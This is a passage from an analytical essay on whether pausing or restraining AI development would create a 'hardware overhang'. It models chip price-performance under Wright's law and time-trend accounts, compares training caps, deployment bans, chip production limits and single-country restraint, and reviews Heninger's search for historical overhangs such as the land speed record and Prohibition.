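Here c₀ is the cost of a given amount of computation when the restraint begins, and c_T is its cost T years later. Z is cumulative chip output, b is Wright's exponent, and a is the yearly rate at which cost would fall if nobody made chips. Price-performance rises by a factor of c₀/c_T if sellers' profit margins stay the same.

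### Five years of restraint in numbers

Suppose that cumulative chip output had been growing at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year, and that cost had been falling at a rate of 0.256. Price-performance would then have risen about 1.3-fold a year, which matches the estimate that Barnett cites for training hardware. The figure for output is only an illustration. Three accounts fit this past equally well, because a + 0.4 × b equals 0.256 in all of them:

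- The time trend explains everything (a = 0.256, b = 0).
- Time and experience each explain half (a = 0.128, b = 0.32).
- Experience explains everything (a = 0, b = 0.64).

Without a restraint, ln(Z_T/Z₀) reaches 0.4 × 5 = 2 after five years. The right-hand side of the formula is then 1.28 under every account, so price-performance rises 3.6-fold (e^1.28).

When the restraint begins, factories are making 0.4 × Z₀ chips a year. If output stays at that rate, five years of production add 2 × Z₀ and cumulative output triples. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the half-and-half account gives 0.128 × 5 + 0.32 × 1.10 = 0.99, a 2.7-fold gain. If output drops by 90 per cent, five years add only 0.2 × Z₀. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18, so the same account gives 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70, a 2.0-fold gain.

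| Chip output over the five years | All time trend | Half and half | All experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Frozen at its yearly level | 3.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Cut by 90 per cent | 3.6-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.1-fold |

The middle column is the most plausible. It implies a learning rate of 20 per cent, the average Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, and it resembles the roughly equal split in the American wartime data. The last column implies a learning rate of 36 per cent, higher than Irwin and Klenow estimated for any generation of memory chip. In the middle column, there are 3.9 years' worth of normal progress in chips during a five-year freeze in output, and 2.7 years' worth if output falls by 90 per cent.

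*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the jump in capability after a pause is likely to be larger the longer the pause lasts. The formula implies the same, but how much larger depends greatly on which account is right. If output stayed frozen for ten years instead of five, the gain in price-performance would rise from 3.6-fold to 13-fold under the time trend, but only from 2.0-fold to 2.8-fold if experience explained everything.

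### What the table leaves out

The table shows how good a new chip would be, but not how many chips the world would own. Factories keep adding to that number even when their yearly output is frozen. If the price of a chip stays constant, all the improvement goes into speed, and nobody throws old chips away, the world's total computing power would grow 27-fold in five years without restraint. It would grow six- to eightfold with output frozen, and less than twofold with output cut by 90 per cent.

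These ranges cover all three accounts, so the dispute between Wright's law and the time trend matters much less for the total computing power in data centres than for the price of the next chip. That total depends mostly on how many chips the factories make.

Forgetting would reduce the gains from experience. If experience faded at 10 per cent a year, a 90 per cent cut in output would leave the industry with less experience after five years than it had at the start. Under the all-experience account, chips would then cost about 15 per cent more than before the restraint, whereas without forgetting they would cost slightly less.

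Demand from other buyers works in the opposite direction. The table shows what happens when total output changes, but AI accounts for only some of the factories' orders. Suppose AI accounts for half of the production from which chip makers learn. If AI companies stopped buying and nobody took their place, output would halve. Price-performance would still rise 2.4-fold in five years under the half-and-half account, and 1.6-fold under the all-experience account.

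The formula also treats a as fixed. If AI sales fund part of the research behind the time trend, a would shrink during a long restraint, and the true gains would be smaller than those in the first two columns.

### A cap on the largest training runs

Some proposals would limit training but keep existing products on sale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous kinds of research and the scale of training while letting people keep access to current AI applications.

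Under a cap of this kind, chip output might not fall. The American think tank CNAS (2026) expected in May that chip production would be the main limit on the growth of AI computing for at least another year. During such a shortage, other customers would probably take any chips that laboratories no longer needed for training, so chip makers would stay in the top row of the table.

Critics therefore object that a cap on large runs alone would leave most of the overhang in place. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause. He assumed that three new generations of graphics card would each be four times as good as the last, a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and developers willing to double their spending every year would contribute a factor of eight. Multiplied together,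 these make the run about 32,000 times larger.

His figures for chips and algorithms are much too high. If price-performance rises 1.3-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the combined gain is about 475-fold. But that is still the full gain developers would have made without the pause, because his calculation assumes that the pause doesn't slow progress in either chips or algorithms.

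If the restraint also froze chip output, research effort and spending, chips would improve 1.9-fold over three years under the half-and-half account, and algorithms would improve 4.3-fold in the simplest model from the previous section. The combined gain would be about eightfold, or roughly one year of normal progress instead of three. Slower progress in chips and algorithms could therefore remove two thirds of the jump described in the overhang objection, but only if the restraint stops the whole industry from growing.

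Another commenter on the post estimated that a pause limited to the largest models would leave about 90 per cent of the problem. He gave no calculation, but the figure is reasonable for chips as long as customers keep buying them. It is less certain for algorithms, because researchers who don't train large models may miss the algorithms that work best at that scale.

The results of two papers by the economist Li Gan depend heavily on the growth of computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not laboratories pause, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it.

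By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start of this period delays its end by only about five months, because laboratories resume with four times as much computing power. The delay would be about eight months if computing power grew at half its usual rate during the pause, and the full 12 months if it did not grow at all. Gan lists the assumption that computing power grows by itself among the model's limitations, and defenders of restraint dispute it. But the assumption is nearly true under a cap that allows sales to continue.

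Laboratories could spend the extra computing power on safety research instead of catching up. In the model, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves seven-eighths for safety research. A government could require laboratories to use it this way when it lifted the cap.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts overhang among the ways restraint could backfire. He also thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers rules that stay in force and let developers move to each new level of capability once they meet the safety standards for that level. Such rules would release the accumulated inputs gradually.

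The details of a cap also affect how much accumulates. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or other records of how people use their products. Sales would continue, but user data would not improve new models, at least until the rule ended.

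A long-lasting cap might also reduce demand. Some investors would leave if better models were years away. Customers might keep buying existing models but stop increasing their use, which would move the industry towards the second row of the table. This seems unlikely in the first year or two while chips are as scarce as they were in 2026.

Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, call this an excuse in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They point out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would enlarge the overhang if a pause came later. His conduct is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it is not evidence of how much computing power would accumulate under a cap.

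### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models without setting an end date, according to the Associated Press.

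These pauses hardly test the reply to the overhang objection, because the companies kept selling their existing products and their suppliers had no reason to expect a lasting fall in orders. Nvidia's revenue rose by 20 per cent from one quarter to the next during the pauses.

A few weeks is also too short to affect the inputs, since even upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. If OpenAI or Anthropic caught up quickly afterwards, that would show only that a laboratory can recover from a short interruption while everyone else keeps working, not what happens after years of lower sales across the whole industry.

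### A limit on deployment

A ban on selling new or existing AI services would reduce the inputs more than a cap on training would, because it would stop the revenue that pays for chips. But laboratories could still train stronger models for themselves with the latest chips and algorithms, so little unused capability would build up inside them. The public would see a jump when companies released several years' worth of improvements at once.

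This would still be harmful if society needs time to adapt. Stein-Perlman argues in a post for AI Impacts that preparing society for more powerful AI seems to require widespread deployment, though alarming demonstrations could partly substitute for it. Safety researchers would lose less, because laboratories could share unreleased models with them.

Chip production would fall only after a delay, because companies would finish many projects already under way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that Meta expects to finish its Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting.

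If chip output kept growing as usual for two years after the ban and then dropped by 90 per cent, price-performance would rise 2.5-fold over the full five years under the half-and-half account, and 1.8-fold if experience explained everything. With an immediate cut, it would rise 2.0-fold and 1.1-fold respectively. The delay therefore removes much of the effect that defenders of restraint expect, although a longer ban would increase it.

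Investors and researchers might react sooner than factories. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues that new technologies depend on hype to attract money and talent, and that even a temporary ban would suggest AI would not be the next big thing. Venture capital could leave quickly and perhaps return quickly. Talented people would respond more slowly, but if students chose other careers and researchers changed fields, replacing them after the ban would take longer.

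If a government combined a limit on deployment with a cap on training, laboratories could not turn better chips and algorithms into stronger models, and those inputs would improve more slowly. The reply that restraint also slows the inputs matters most in this case, because an overhang would build up but lost sales would make it much smaller.

### A limit on chip production

If a government limited how many chips factories could make but not how developers used them, hardly any overhang would build up. Developers would use all the computing power they could get, so the capability they built would stay close to what their inputs allowed. Writing for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman accepts a related point, that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to policies that make computing power more expensive.

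Chips might still get better during the restraint, because toolmakers and designers could continue their research. In the bottom row of the table, price-performance doubles in five years under the half-and-half account even though factories make only a tenth as many chips. When the limit ended, companies would have to rebuild production before they could take full advantage of the improvement. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred a pause in building chip factories for this reason, arguing that the owner of a large factory that opens five years late cannot make up the lost time as software developers can.

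Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly if computing power for experiments stopped growing. Developers might put more effort into saving computation, but they could use each saving as soon as they found it. The savings would therefore speed up AI progress during the restraint and would not build up for use when it ended.

Limiting chips could also make an agreement to stop training more durable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. If the country that is behind secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.74 months, even though neither country had advanced in the meantime. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond.

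Inspections would have to become more thorough, and therefore more costly, to make up for the lost time. In Gan's main example, this makes the agreement unsustainable after 18.9 months. Slower growth in computing power would let the agreement last longer. The timing comes from assumed payoffs and costs, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not predict how long a real agreement would last.

AI Futures Project shares the concern about stockpiles. It compares computing power left unused under an international agreement to dry tinder, which could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its Plan A, a scenario for cooperation between the United States and China, addresses this risk by making new data centres easy to destroy. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival country could hold a kill switch for the new computers, or each side could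 build them in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China.

Destroying chips would remove the existing stock but not the knowledge of how to make better ones. It would also require each country to let a rival destroy equipment worth many billions of dollars when relations had already broken down. Limiting production avoids that problem because the chips are never made, but customers would have to do without them throughout the restraint.

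### A restraint in one country

If one country restrained its developers and the rest of the world carried on, the inputs would keep improving almost everywhere. The restrained country's laboratories could later buy the same chips as everyone else and read what their rivals had published. They might catch up quickly, but they would be repeating advances others had already made, so the world's most capable AI would not suddenly improve unless the restrained country had been far ahead.

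The effect on chips depends on which country imposes the restraint. The largest cloud and internet companies, which are mostly American, account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A limit that stopped American companies from buying AI chips would therefore reduce demand almost as much as a worldwide limit. An American cap on training alone would have little effect on demand, since the same companies could use their chips to serve customers.

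As long as export controls remained, China could not easily buy the chips that American companies no longer wanted, and its own industry could not replace them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would produce total AI computing power equal to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate already assumes that Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public forecast.

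Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because there would be fewer new American models and algorithms to copy. Gan's model also gives 12 months when 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. This does not confirm the estimate, because Gan took the 12-month figure from AI Futures Project and adjusted the model to fit it.

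American restraint could therefore slow progress in algorithms in China as well as in the United States, at least for a while. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and a country can do it only for as long as its lead lasts. A restraint of about a year would be too short to affect chip factories much. If the country ended it for fear of being overtaken, its laboratories would still have most of the improved inputs and a strong reason to use them as fast as they could.

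### Heninger's search for past overhangs

No country has restrained AI for long enough to settle these questions, so Heninger looked for evidence in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies in an AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress and from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most with figures for both cost and production.

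He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Whenever he found that pattern, he investigated the cause. He counted a case as overhang only if something outside the technology had stopped progress and better inputs explained the recovery. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed.

The cause of a pause matters because a technology can stall without any outside restraint. The graph that looked most like overhang showed how much data optical cables could carry over a given distance. Progress stalled because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. When engineers had made all three, performance caught up with the old trend. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and invented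 another. Both slowdowns had technical causes, so neither shows what happens when a law stops progress.

The nearest case he found was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. They set a new one in 1947 but made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again.

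Heninger doubts that this case tells us much about AI, because few people cared about the record and teams spent relatively little on it. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier. He also says that racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the pause in racing could not slow the engines' development. But AI accounts for much of the demand for graphics processors and all of the demand for Google's TPUs, chips made specifically for AI. He therefore expects restraint on AI to slow progress in its chips.

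American Prohibition (1920 to 1933) seemed a promising test because industrial methods improved during those years and producers in other countries kept making alcohol. If overhang is common, American drinks should have become much cheaper to make once the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. But the ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less money to spend, so consumption is a poor guide to the cost of production.

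His last example is nuclear power. American reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates hope that looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. If the old trend had continued, hidden by the regulations, looser rules should cut costs by a factor of about a million, which nobody expects.

The factor of a million comes from fitting a line to only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and extending it by more than half a century. Heninger concedes that costs would probably not have followed that line for so long in any case. No government has removed the rules, so the example shows only what people expect would happen if one did.

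### How much the missing examples prove

Heninger concludes that overhang is possible but should not be expected by default, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or more slowly. He searched many technologies, but only a few could have provided a test. For a test, something outside the technology had to stop progress while the technology's inputs kept improving, and the obstacle then had to disappear.

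With so few cases, finding no overhang would prove little. Suppose five technologies met the conditions and overhang follows 45 per cent of such pauses. There would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the five showed it. Heninger does not say how many cases were suitable. Of the three he describes in detail, Prohibition has no cost data and the restrictions on nuclear power never ended. Only the land speed record meets all the conditions, and its progress sped up after the pause.

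He did see many graphs in which growth after a pause was no faster than before. They are evidence against a general rule of catching up, but he does not say what caused most of the pauses. Production also mostly grew steadily, so the data contain few interruptions to study, a weakness that Nagy and colleagues found in similar records.

A reader of Heninger's post suggested another case, the naval treaties of the 1920s. These limited the number of battleships, and navies expanded enormously after the limits lapsed in 1936. Heninger looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' navies and found something like overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. A specialist then convinced him that the figures were not accurate to within a factor of two. A navy's size also depends mainly on how much its government wants to spend, and the Second World War would have caused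 a building boom with or without a treaty.

Politics may partly explain why such cases are rare. Heninger points out that governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules remain tighter than before the halt. If AI followed this pattern, much of the overhang might never be released. But it could still be released if a court struck down the ban or a frightened government suddenly repealed it.

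Other readers objected that AI differs from most technologies. In most fields, progress depends on research into the product itself, so pausing that research leaves little to catch up on afterwards. In AI, the main obstacle may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause as long as somebody kept improving chips. One reader added that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has repeatedly advanced when new hardware let researchers try algorithms that had been too expensive to run.

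The history of graphics processors supports the overhang argument. AI developers made rapid progress once they adopted chips whose development gamers had paid for, which shows how quickly AI can absorb existing computing power. This was not overhang after a restraint, though, because no ban had held the developers back.

The land speed record may therefore be a better comparison for some restraints than Heninger allows. Armed forces and airlines kept buying jet engines while nobody was setting records, so better engines were available when drivers wanted them. If only large training runs were capped, customers of existing AI products would likewise keep paying for better chips. If those customers had to stop buying too, chipmakers would have much less reason to improve their chips, just as engine makers would have had much less reason to improve their engines if airlines had stopped flying.
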